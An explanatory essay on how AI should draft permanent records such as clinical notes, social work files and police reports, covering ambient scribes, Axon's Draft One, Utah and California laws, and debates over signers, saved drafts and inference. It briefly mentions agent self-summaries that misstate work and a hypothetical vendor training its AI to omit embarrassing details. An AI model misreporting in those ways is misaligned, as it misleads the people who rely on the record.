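# How AI should write in permanent records such as medical notes, case files and logs

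## What changes when an answer becomes a record

Most people encounter AI writing as a reply to a question they typed, and they decide what to make of it. But a good deal of AI writing is now kept on file. Doctors use software to draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, social workers use it for case notes, and police officers use it for incident reports. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) keep logs of what they did. Each of these texts is a *record*, which an organisation files as the official account of an event and other people later rely on.

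The clearest case is medicine, where software called an *ambient scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes one that 198 emergency physicians in Alberta, Canada, used for 22,148 sessions in eight months. Social work has adopted AI quickly too. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool in 2025.

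When the same sentence appears in a chat window and in a medical file, the difference is what happens to it afterwards.

### Reply and record

Someone who gets a puzzling chat reply can ask what it meant, but the reader of a record usually can't. When a nurse who wasn't at the appointment opens the note three years later, the doctor who was there may have left or forgotten the conversation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the audio and the transcript once a professional has signed off the summary. If they do, the note is the only account of the conversation, apart from what the people present remember.

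A chat reply normally has one reader, who knows why they asked, but a clinical note is read by other clinicians, auditors, perhaps a court, and the patient, who has a legal right to a copy. Software also uses some of its contents without anyone reading them. *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, from the health data standards organisation HL7, describes the allergy list as a safety tool that feeds automated prescribing alerts. A program that matches a drug code against that list will not detect doubt expressed in the accompanying text.

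A reply mostly matters for the few minutes it takes someone to read it and act, but a record can stay in use for decades. General practices in England and Wales must keep a patient's record for ten years after the patient's death, according to the BMA's *Retention of health records*, so a line about a small child may still be in use eighty years later.

Unlike a chat reply, a record carries the name of a *signer*, the professional who approves the draft and is responsible for it. NHS England makes the user of an AI scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of whatever goes into the record. It also suggests ending letters with a line saying that the scribe helped and that a professional has reviewed the content and takes responsibility for it. Later readers therefore have good reason to treat every sentence as the doctor's own, even if the doctor only skimmed some of them.

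When a user objects in a chat, the next reply replaces the last, but a mistake in a health record stays there. NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* tells staff to keep a wrong entry readable rather than delete it, because colleagues may have acted on it and may later need it to justify what they did. On paper, staff put a single line through the error, initial it and write the correct information. Electronic systems log each change, and staff must explain why they made it. Under these rules, a working diagnosis that was reasonable at the time does not count as an error if later tests ruled it out, and it also stays in the record. A patient who disputes an entry that the professional stands by can add a comment but cannot normally have the entry removed.

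Mistakes are therefore much easier to fix before a note is filed. A draft can be corrected with a few keystrokes, but once the note is filed, the correction requires an annotation, an explanation and a search for any other records that repeat the mistake.

### How an ambient scribe produces a note

The clinician tells the patient about the scribe and starts a recording, often on a phone. In Alberta, recordings averaged 7.6 minutes. Speech recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript and labels who said what (diarisation). A large language model writes a structured draft from the transcript and a template for the kind of note the clinician wants. The Alberta pilot used WhisperX for the transcript and OpenAI's GPT-4o for the draft, and 42% of its users customised at least one template.

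A record's *source* is whatever it draws on, such as sound, a transcript, footage or system events. Audio is not always the only source. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists products that also pull in information from existing health records, attach clinical codes, write referral letters and fill in fields of the record directly. So a draft can properly contain things that nobody said during the visit.

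The clinician then reads, edits, signs and files the draft. In an August 2026 walk-through from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, a surgeon advises reviewing the draft while the visit is still fresh in memory. Alberta's physicians file the note by copying and pasting it into the health record. NHS England wants organisations to eliminate this step because it can introduce errors.

Mistakes at each stage carry over into the next. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that the language model works mainly from the transcript. A misheard word there looks the same as a correctly heard one. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, lists typical results, including missing information, words credited to the wrong speaker, unsupported insertions and reversals of meaning. For example, if the software credits a doctor's question, "Allergic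 to penicillin?", to the patient and drops the question mark, the model may record the question as an allergy.

### The four parts of a SOAP note

Scribes typically arrange the draft as a SOAP note (Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan), a format that the physician Larry Weed devised about half a century ago. StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, explains what goes under each heading.

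*Subjective* holds what the patient, or someone close to the patient, reports. *Objective* holds what the clinician measures or observes, such as vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Stomach pain is a symptom and goes under Subjective, while tenderness that the doctor finds by pressing on the abdomen is a sign and goes under Objective. *Assessment* gives the diagnosis, or a list of possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with the reasoning behind it. *Plan* lists the tests, treatment and referrals that follow.

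*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* gives a simple example. A patient reports a headache and poor sleep (Subjective). The patient's vital signs are normal, but the temples are tender (Objective). The clinician concludes that stress and lack of sleep are probably the cause (Assessment) and recommends an over-the-counter painkiller, stress management and regular sleep (Plan).

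The headings show whether a statement is somebody's report, a measurement or a conclusion, so a model makes a judgement each time it sorts a sentence under one. Allergies are an awkward case because StatPearls allows them under either Subjective or Objective, and the same words look much more like an established fact under Objective. The format also has no built-in way to show how things change over time, which matters for a claim that may be decades old.

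### Case notes, police reports and agents' logs

Social work notes are made in much the same way. A conversation is recorded, transcribed and often summarized, and a professional then takes full responsibility for the text. The people in these files are often vulnerable, and the notes can become evidence in court. Police officers can have software draft an incident report from body-camera audio. The officer then signs the report, and lawyers on both sides later read it.

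Agents' logs resemble clinical notes less closely. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes Hyperscribe, a system that processes a consultation in short chunks and turns it into structured updates to the patient's chart. Hyperscribe logs every exchange with a language model and labels it by stage of work. A log like that records system events directly. An agent's own written summary of its work ("all tests passed") is closer to a clinical note because it can leave things out or get them wrong, though often no human signs it.

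### An invented example: the penicillin call

In an invented case, a woman phones her doctor's practice about a sore throat. Near the end of the call, she mentions that someone may have told her as a child that she was allergic to penicillin, but she isn't sure. Nobody asks what happened or when.

Suppose first that she had typed the same remark to a chatbot. A good reply might run:

> Many people with a childhood "penicillin allergy" turn out not to be allergic. Do you know what happened at the time, such as a rash, swelling, trouble breathing or an upset stomach? Have you taken amoxicillin or another penicillin since? Until a clinician has looked into it, it's safest to mention the allergy to anyone who prescribes for you and not to test it yourself.

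The opening claim is sound. About 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy, but less than 1% of all patients are truly allergic, according to CDC's *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy*. Viral rashes, a relative's allergy or ordinary diarrhoea from an antibiotic can all lead to a false label, and a real allergy can fade with time. The reply's questions are close to the ones CDC suggests clinicians ask. The reply can be general because the woman can answer those questions, and her answers will improve the next reply.

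Now suppose a scribe drafts the note of the telephone call and writes:

> Allergy: penicillin

Every word of that line has some basis in the call, but a reader would conclude something the caller never claimed. The next doctor would see an established allergy and prescribe something else, perhaps a broader antibiotic that works less well for the caller and adds to resistance. Leaving the remark out would be no safer, since she may really be allergic. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, reports that computerised records in general practice often cannot distinguish an intolerance from an allergy, which leads to false labels, particularly when the reaction was many years ago.

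A careful entry would look more like this:

> Drug allergy status: unable to ascertain. Patient says someone may have told her in childhood that she was allergic to penicillin; she is not sure. Unconfirmed. [Not discussed on the call: what the reaction was, when it happened, any penicillin since. Signer to ask, or check earlier records.]

NICE permits three allergy statuses: "drug allergy", "none known" and "unable to ascertain". For a documented allergy, it also asks for at least the drug, the nature and severity of the reaction, and its date. Two of those are missing here. The bracket reads "not discussed" because "unknown" would suggest that somebody had asked.

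The coded data behind a note can carry the same doubt. HL7's format has a field for how certain an allergy is, with values that include "unconfirmed", "confirmed" and "refuted", and another for who was involved in reporting it. A sample penicillin entry in an early draft of HL7 Australia's *AU Core Implementation Guide* marks the allergy as unconfirmed and names the person who asserted it separately from the general practitioner who recorded it. Where several substances might have caused a reaction, HL7 recommends listing each as "unconfirmed" so that automated safety checks can still run. But the certainty field is optional, so software can leave it blank.

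The careful entry is nearly fifty words long, compared with two for the bad line. A file full of entries that long would be slow to read.

The call also illustrates the terms for what can go wrong. An *omission* is something that mattered in the source and is missing from the record. A note that didn't mention penicillin would contain one, and so does "Allergy: penicillin", which leaves out who reported the allergy and that she was unsure. A *fabrication* is content that nothing in the source supports, such as "penicillin: anaphylaxis aged six". A *hedge* is wording that shows how sure someone is, such as "may have" and "not sure" in the call. Removing the hedges produces *certainty inflation*, a rewrite that states a claim more firmly than its source did. Later copies can repeat the overstated claim long after the call.

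The bracket in the careful entry is a *marked gap*, a visible note that something is unknown or that the signer must supply it. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) found errors in 31 of 44 drafts from simulated visits. Most of the errors were omissions, which Biro suggests may be the hardest kind to catch. A reviewer can see a wrong sentence in the draft but has to remember the visit to notice a missing one. A marked gap shows the reviewer where information is missing.

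### Two disagreements

Almost everyone would agree that "Allergy: penicillin" is a poor note of that call, but people disagree about what should keep it out of the file. NHS England relies on the signer, who must check every draft. Parker heard from some social workers who spend a few minutes on such checks and others who spend hours, and considers it unclear how well the checks work. Keeping the recording would let anyone compare the note with it later, but it would mean storing many private conversations. A stricter option is to keep AI drafts out of some records entirely.

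They also disagree about what the text itself may contain. On a strict view, a draft should include only what somebody said, measured or did. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues at Augnito Research reject this limit for medicine in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026). They call clinical documentation "fundamentally an act of interpretation rather than transcription" and would let a draft include an *inference*, a conclusion drawn from the source that nobody stated in it, provided a trained clinician would draw it too. Suppose the caller had added that she took amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, last winter with no trouble. A doctor might well conclude that she is probably not allergic now. Nobody on the call said so, so a scribe following the strict view would leave that conclusion out, while one following Vachhani and colleagues could include it.

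## What should protect the record: the signer, the saved source, or a ban

NHS England relies on the signer, but some critics of AI-written police reports think a signature isn't enough because nobody can check the signer. They want agencies to keep the software's first draft. Others would ban AI from drafting certain records. None of these safeguards relies on the AI to word its text well, and organisations can combine them. California, for example, requires both a signature and a saved first draft.

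### The signer as the safeguard

In May 2026 Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, criticised the province for approving AI scribes without adequately evaluating them. Stephen Crawford, the minister in charge of procurement, disagreed, saying that medical practitioners will always review the notes before anyone makes a decision, according to a Canadian Press story on the news site CJME. He added that invented content had turned up only in testing, and that doctors who use the scribes save five to seven hours a week. Spence pointed out that scribes were already in use, including by her own doctor.

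Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, also rely on the signer, though they think much less of the drafts. In a study summarised in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they found that AI notes scored lower than human ones. They concluded that clinicians should treat a scribe's output as a draft to review and edit, not a substitute for their own note.

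In policing, the company Axon takes a similar approach with Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first-person report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) tells officers that careful review is "YOUR responsibility". Before filing, an officer types their name under a statement. The default statement says that the officer has reviewed the report in detail, that it accurately represents "my recollection of the reported events", and that the officer agrees to testify to its accuracy if needed.

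One argument for making the signer responsible is that a court can question an officer and a regulator can discipline a doctor, but neither has much power to hold a language model accountable. If the signer and the software company shared responsibility, each could blame the other when a note turned out to be wrong. Making one named person answerable avoids this and gives that person a reason to read the draft.

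The signer was also there and may remember things the transcript lacks. Someone who has only the transcript can catch a sentence that it contradicts, but the doctor may remember that the patient pointed to the left knee while saying "this one". Draft One is designed to draw on the signer's memory by leaving a bracketed [INSERT] statement where the audio lacked something the report needs, like the marked gap in the careful penicillin entry. The officer can't submit a report that still contains one of these statements, but can delete the statement without filling the gap.

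This doesn't help much with an AI agent's account of work it did overnight. Whoever approves that summary has no memory of the events and has to check the system's own logs.

A doctor's or officer's signature looks the same whether they studied the draft or glanced at it. Axon offers police agencies optional settings meant to make officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another makes officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, though moving words around counts as a change. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) recounts that Axon's chief executive conceded most agencies said they wouldn't use the first setting. Jay Stanley is an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which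 opposes the software. Officers can also partly avoid the signing step, because Draft One lets them copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before it asks for a signature.

Those who would rely on the signer can answer that people signed hurried notes long before AI. They can also argue that exhausted doctors write bad notes, so a tool that lightens the work might improve the record even if some review is careless. That argument depends on how much work the tools save.

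### How much time scribes save

The minister's five to seven hours a week is much more than randomised trials suggest. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing scribe called Nabla, or carry on as usual. The trial lasted two months, and physicians in the two scribe groups had 48,349 patient visits.

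Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing each note than the control group. Those with DAX spent 1.7% less, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no effect. Both scribe groups did somewhat better than the control group on questionnaires about burnout and workload. The physicians also reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, so the drafts still needed checking.

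These averages probably understate how much time a scribe saves when a doctor uses it, because physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If all of Nabla's savings came from the visits where it ran, it cut writing time in those visits by roughly a third. Even at that rate, a doctor would save five hours a week only if they had been spending more than fifteen on notes, which some may well do. Crawford's average also covers only doctors who use scribes, and they may be the ones with the most paperwork.

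The evidence on burnout is more encouraging. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks. All of them eventually got a scribe, but in random order, so the researchers could compare clinicians who had it with those still waiting. Burnout scores improved with the scribe. In both trials the doctors knew whether they had one, which could easily influence their answers to a questionnaire about stress. This matters less for writing time, which the computer records.

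For police reports, the company's figures differ more from the independent evidence. When Axon launched Draft One, it said trials at police agencies had saved officers about an hour of paperwork a day, and a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported an 82% drop in report-writing time. Both figures appear in Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). But Stanley cites a randomised trial in one police department, the first study of the technology by criminologists. In that trial, officers using AI wrote their reports no faster than those without it.

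Saving time can also conflict with careful review. Comparing a draft with one's memory takes a few minutes, and a busy signer can save that time by skipping the check. In a trial that measures only writing time, the skipped check will look like a benefit.

### Keeping the first draft

Someone who reads a signed police report months later may want to know which words were the officer's. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that this was often impossible to find out with Axon's Draft One. EFF had studied Axon's manuals, along with police emails, policies and reports obtained through public records requests. An officer edited the draft in a browser, signed the statement and pasted the text into the police department's own system. The draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs showed that the officer had requested a draft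 and signed for it, but not who wrote which words.

Axon deliberately designed Draft One not to store drafts. A product manager explained at a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys' offices. In US criminal cases, prosecutors must hand over evidence that could help the defendant, and a saved draft that differed from the signed report might qualify. A colleague at Axon added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every version of a report. EFF answers that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors.

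EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" through a conversation just to show that they are listening. Suppose the final report presents this as a confession. If the officer chose that wording, the defence can ask in court what the officer saw and heard that justified it. If the software chose it and the officer missed it, the "confession" is only a misreading of a transcript. A saved draft would show whether the officer or the software chose the wording. EFF also pointed out at the end of 2025 that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could claim that "the AI wrote that", which would be hard to disprove without the draft.

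### What Utah and California require

Utah passed the first law on this, SB 180, which took effect in May 2025 and is set out in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, goes further. Its text is in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, under the title *California SB 524*.

| | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 |
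|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Police reports and other law enforcement records made wholly or partly with generative AI | Official reports that AI drafted from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation |
| Label | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content | The name of each AI program, plus a fixed sentence saying that AI wrote all or part of the report |
| Signature | The author certifies having read and reviewed the record for accuracy | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
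| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it for as long as it keeps the report |
| Audit trail | No duty to keep one | Must identify who used the AI and any footage behind the report |
| Software company | No limits | May not sell or share the agency's data or use it for most other purposes, but may use it to fix and improve the system |

By signing, an author in Utah vouches for having done a check, while an officer in California vouches for the facts. In California, a draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement. This should make saved drafts less alarming for police, since a lawyer can't treat the software's mistake as something the officer once said.

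The California Police Chiefs Association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California still opposed the California bill because of the administrative burden, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The burden seems modest where a department was already keeping track. Police in Fresno, who adopted the software early, said they already produced disclosures and audit trails and needed only a minor change to put the label on every page. Senator Jesse Arreguín, the bill's author, wasn't trying to get rid of the software. In his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, he warns about hallucinations but also credits AI with reducing the time police spend on reports.

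When the governor signed the bill, EFF noted that Draft One couldn't comply as it then stood. Unless Axon changed it, police would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using the product. Axon told reporters that it was committed to following the law, and its guide gives December 2025 as the release date for a feature that saves the draft as the officer first saw it, but no edited versions. The feature is available only in the United States and is off until an agency turns it on.

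A saved draft can still leave doubt about who wrote what. Before Draft One writes the draft, an officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store those details, and the log shows only that the officer supplied some. Suppose the saved draft states that a driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions a smell on the recording. Either the officer supplied that detail or the software made it up, and the draft looks the same in both cases. SB 524 doesn't clearly solve this problem, because the audit trail it requires has to cover only the person and the footage.

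SB 524 contains no penalty for an agency that ignores it. Utah's law requires agencies to warn their staff that breaking the agency's AI policy can lead to discipline. Another bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would require agencies to publish which safeguards they switch on, such as planted errors or minimum edits. Under the February 2026 version, courts could still use the evidence if an agency failed to comply.

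In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a man accused of drunk driving after learning from a disclosure that the officer had used AI to formulate the arrest report. The judge did not find probable cause, the reasonable grounds that police need for an arrest (Henderson, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, 2026). The case may come back to court (ABC News, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*, 2026). Prosecutors in Maricopa County have since sent police proposed wording for AI disclosures, after a court commissioner complained of too little information about AI's role in this case and in a domestic violence arrest (The Phoenix Focal, *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance*, 2026).

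The Arizona case is evidence that a label is not enough. The disclosure gave the judge a reason to doubt the report but no way to resolve the doubt. With access to the first draft, the judge could at least have seen what the officer changed.

### Should anyone keep the recording?

A first draft shows what the signer changed, but not whether the draft was right. Suppose the practice in the penicillin example had saved the scribe's draft, and both the draft and the signed note read "Allergy: penicillin". Comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake. Only the recording of the call would show that the caller had said "may have" and that she wasn't sure.

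Medicine tends to take the opposite approach to California's, and NHS England has good reasons for letting organisations delete their recordings. A consultation contains much that doesn't belong in a file, such as a remark about a husband's drinking or a worry that turned out to be nothing. Stolen recordings would expose all of it, in the patients' own voices. Patients who know the recording will be kept may also say less, which makes the note worse.

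Police agencies already store their footage as evidence, so keeping a text file beside it exposes very little that the footage doesn't. But a clinic that kept its audio would create a large new collection of private conversations.

As a compromise, a clinic could keep the audio for a few weeks, until the patient has had a chance to read the note and object, or keep it only for patients who agree. Either would help with mistakes that are noticed quickly. But a false allergy label may cause harm twenty years later, long after the clinic has deleted any short-term recording. For errors like that, the note still has to be worded to show any doubt.

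The same problem can arise with police drafts. Axon lets agencies delete a saved draft automatically when they delete the footage behind it, and it warns them not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than footage. In California, an agency that overlooked the warning could break the law.

### Writing from memory first

Stanley's main argument for a ban would hold even if the software never made a mistake. An officer's memory and the body camera footage are separate evidence about an event. The camera records things the officer missed, and the officer notices things the camera can't, such as a smell or whether someone seemed frightened or hostile. If software writes the report from the footage, Stanley argues, the footage is the only evidence left, and the report is a summary of it.

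The summary can also damage an officer's memory, because what people learn after an event can change what they remember of it. An officer who reads a fluent account may later remember the account instead of the event. The ACLU therefore wants officers to give a statement before they see any video or other evidence, which will still be available afterwards.

The case for relying on the signer depends on the signer being able to check the draft against what they remember. If reading the draft alters that memory, the check is weaker than it looks, and the signer won't notice. Officers who sign Axon's default statement confirm that the report matches their recollection, but they do so after reading the draft.

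Stanley also worries that a dishonest officer who searched someone without good reason could justify it afterwards with a background remark that the software picked up but the officer never heard. Stanley also cites the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who argues that having to write down the reasons for a stop or a search reminds officers of the limits on their power. An officer who edits a finished justification gets less of that reminder.

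Under the ACLU's rule, officers who have written an account from memory can still watch the footage and add to it, and a reader can then see which parts came from memory and which from the footage. This answers the objection that memory changes too easily to be preferred to a recording. The objection has some support, since the Fort Collins sergeant said that Draft One's reports included statements and actions that officers could easily have missed on their own. Writing the account first would take longer, though, and much of the software's appeal is that it is supposed to be quick.

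Axon could also point to its advice that officers say aloud, during the incident, what they see and what they are deciding. This records their impressions earlier than any written report could. But an officer who knows that software will draft the report from the audio can speak with the report in mind.

Despite its opposition, the ACLU would allow some AI. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account, which software could transcribe and lightly edit, with the audio kept on file. Draft One now has an option that looks similar, in which an officer can skip the footage, dictate what happened and get a report. But Axon doesn't keep the dictation, and it tells officers that the software will "polish" their details. If the officer selects footage, the software reads the transcript first and suggests details to add, so the officer's account isn't independent of the recording.

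The argument from memory is strongest where the signer's conduct may be in question. A police officer's report often serves to justify the officer's actions, and a social worker's note may have to justify removing a child from a family. Most clinical notes exist so that the next clinician can treat the patient, which doesn't require the doctor's memory as separate evidence, although that memory would matter if the patient later sued. Even in routine care, a doctor who jots down a diagnosis before opening the draft can compare the two.

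### Prosecutors who refuse AI reports

Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for legislators. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narratives written with AI assistance. Its memo, which EFF quotes, gives a narrower reason than the ACLU's. The office was concerned about "some of the products on the market now" and hoped that AI reports would soon become reliable. Better software could therefore end the refusal, but it would not resolve the ACLU's point about memory. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of police departments use AI for reports, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution without refusing AI-assisted reports, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026).

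Axon started with a partial ban. By default, Draft One doesn't write reports about felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, though agencies can switch those on. Axon presented this as a way to gain experience on minor cases first. But Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that most of the agencies then using the product used it "on all incidents". A default that customers can change is a weak restriction when they want the time savings. This one also restricts serious cases, where a ban is easiest to justify but there is usually other evidence. In minor cases, Ferguson notes, the police report is often the only account besides the defendant's.

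In August 2026 the ACLU added an argument about software makers' incentives. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company may sell police both report-writing software and other equipment, which gives it an interest in how reports describe that equipment. It could train its AI to leave out an embarrassing detail about its own product. A supporter of saved drafts might reply that comparing the draft with the footage would expose such an omission, but someone would have to make the comparison and know what to look for.

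A ban is also hard to enforce unless prosecutors can recognise AI-written reports. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for their Draft One reports, the department replied that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, puts a disclosure at the bottom of every such report, and a search for the words "draft one" found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025. Axon's current guide describes a usage report that covers a whole agency, but the police would have to run it and pass the results to prosecutors.

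## What the text may say: only what was established, or what a professional would infer

An organisation that allows AI drafts has to decide what they may contain. Two companies have given nearly opposite answers. Axon promises police a draft that contains only what the microphone picked up, while researchers at Augnito think a clinical note written that way would be poor.

### The strict view

On the strict view, a draft contains only what its source supports. It keeps the source's degree of certainty, so a caller's "may have" never becomes "has". The draft has a marked gap wherever the source lacks needed information.

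The main argument for this rule is that readers can't tell good guesses from facts when both are written in the same confident prose in the same signed file. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found commercial scribe software filling in unknowns with invented details.

A draft that left things out without marking them would also be strict, but signers would have to search for the omissions. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that this search brings back some of the work a scribe should remove.

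Axon says it calibrated the model underlying Draft One "to prevent speculation or embellishments", according to Police Magazine. Stanley quotes an Axon executive who told prosecutors, "We turn off all the creativity, so that it sticks to the facts." The executive said Axon also adds a "law enforcement layer" of instructions about what a good report includes and when to prompt the officer for more. Stanley objects that outsiders can't read those instructions. For all the public knows, one of them could tell the model to avoid portraying the officer as breaking the law.

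Axon's *Study Overview* opens with a sample draft of about 250 words, in which an officer stops a driver for speeding in a school zone and gives a warning. The draft contains seven placeholders. One, "[INSERT method of speed determination]", is for how the officer knew the driver was speeding. Others are for the condition of the licence, the reason for giving a warning instead of a citation, and what happened after the camera stopped.

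The speed placeholder is a good argument for the strict view. A language model could easily have written that the officer used radar, and that would probably have been true. But if the officer had judged the speed by eye, the record would have been wrong on the point a driver is most likely to contest.

Even this draft isn't entirely strict, though. In it, Mike provides his licence "without incident" and the officer returns it "after a brief check". Draft One works from sound alone, and nobody would have said aloud that the licence was handed over without incident. These are small, safe inferences, and a report without any would be little more than a transcript. A workable version of the strict view therefore has to allow some inference, and its supporters need to explain where they would stop.

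### What a placeholder asks for

A placeholder can also suggest to the officer what to write. For example, "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]" presupposes that the officer had a justification. This hardly matters for a warning, but it would matter a great deal for a search, because an officer who had no good reason at the time would learn from the placeholder that the report needs one.

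This is plausible, since Resch's *Generative Suspicion* lists legal justifications among the details that Draft One's placeholders leave for officers to fill in. In a review on the legal site Jotwell, Mary Fan describes Andrew Ferguson's related worry that details an AI supplies from patterns in other reports could cover up a lack of probable cause. A placeholder is less bad than that, since the officer still has to supply the words. More neutral wording would help, such as "[Reason for the search not stated on the recording]", which shows what is missing without implying that it exists.

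Officers can also delete a placeholder without answering it, and EFF (2025) reported that a bug had let officers get around the product's guardrails at least three times. Some agencies require officers to change a minimum share of the words. Axon counts a typed answer towards that minimum but not a deletion, which gives officers a slight reason to answer, though they can also reach the minimum by editing other sentences.

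Axon's own study suggests that the finished reports are no less complete than ordinary ones. Twenty-four outside experts rated 59 reports that officers wrote with Draft One and 59 that officers wrote alone, without knowing which were which. The Draft One reports averaged 3.83 out of 5 for completeness and the others 3.73, a difference that was not significant. But Axon doesn't mention comparing the reports with the footage. If an officer deleted the placeholder about speed, an expert who had only the text might not have noticed the omission.

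Software can also ask the officer for details before it writes anything, as Draft One does when it suggests details to add. Truleo's chief executive told the US Justice Department's COPS Office that the company's rival product, Field Notes, prompts officers after a domestic call to document any children, with their names, birth dates and injuries. Some products interview the officer aloud, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The advantage of asking first is that the officer answers before reading a polished account that might influence the answer.

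### A note as interpretation

One reason not to limit a record to what was established is that doctors often don't say what they are thinking. In the worked example in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months, not always with food. The doctor finds that his abdomen is tender and orders a breath test for H. pylori, "a bacteria that can cause ulcers". The doctor then stops the ibuprofen and starts a drug to protect the stomach lining.

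The doctor never names a diagnosis, but the AI-written note lists peptic ulcer disease and acid reflux under Assessment. Most clinicians who read the transcript could see that the doctor had an ulcer in mind, and a note with that plan and no diagnosis would leave the next clinician to work out what the drug was for. The researchers warn that if developers penalise models for such inferences, the models will write notes that are faithful to the transcript but incomplete and possibly dangerous.

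They sort the claims in a note into five tiers:

| Tier | Kind of claim | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | The patient reports a headache, and the note has "headache" | Supported |
| 2 | Paraphrase, or another name for the same drug | "Pain after every meal" becomes "postprandial pain"; Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) | Supported |
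| 4 | Speculated overreach | The patient reports no family history, and the note has a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | The patient denies drinking, and the note has an alcohol-related problem | Hallucinated |

The example of overreach is an odd choice because it looks like a contradiction. A better example elsewhere is a family history of colorectal cancer when nobody in the consultation had mentioned cancer.

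The disagreement is about inference. People who want the record to contain only what was established would object to a diagnosis that the doctor never gave, but hardly any of them would object to "postprandial" for "after meals".

### The test on 100 transcripts

The Augnito researchers tested how much the definition of a hallucination matters. They had a language model write a note for each of 100 anonymised consultations from a range of specialties. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text, then checked the claims in the notes under two sets of instructions.

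Under the literal instructions, the judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated if it contained anything not directly stated in the conversation. Under the other instructions, it had to accept paraphrases and any "medically reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw", and to call something a hallucination only as a last resort. Invented drugs, doses and tests still counted as hallucinations, as did diagnoses that the symptoms didn't suggest. With these instructions, the judge could also search a store of medical terms and drug names.

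The literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average and the second judge 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The researchers conclude that most of what the literal judge flagged was sound clinical writing.

Augnito is a vendor, so it benefits from a definition that removes three quarters of the apparent errors. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but the literal judge was a weak comparison because it counted synonyms as errors. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". In the published breakdown of the ulcer visit, the two judges disagreed about ten claims, and five of those were translations of this kind. The researchers don't give the same split for all 100 notes, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came from accepting inferences rather than synonyms.

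The close match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers report average rates rather than agreement on particular claims. Two reviewers can each flag a tenth of the claims without flagging any of the same ones.

Fox and colleagues, who don't sell any of the scribes they tested, ran a similar experiment but drew a different conclusion. They gave one model 1,295 suspected errors to review. Told to dismiss a suspected error wherever it could defend the note, the model upheld 9.3% of them. Told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0%. They don't think either standard gives the true rate. They also cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and reached only fair agreement. This is a problem for a rule based on what "a trained clinician" would infer, because trained clinicians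 may infer different things.

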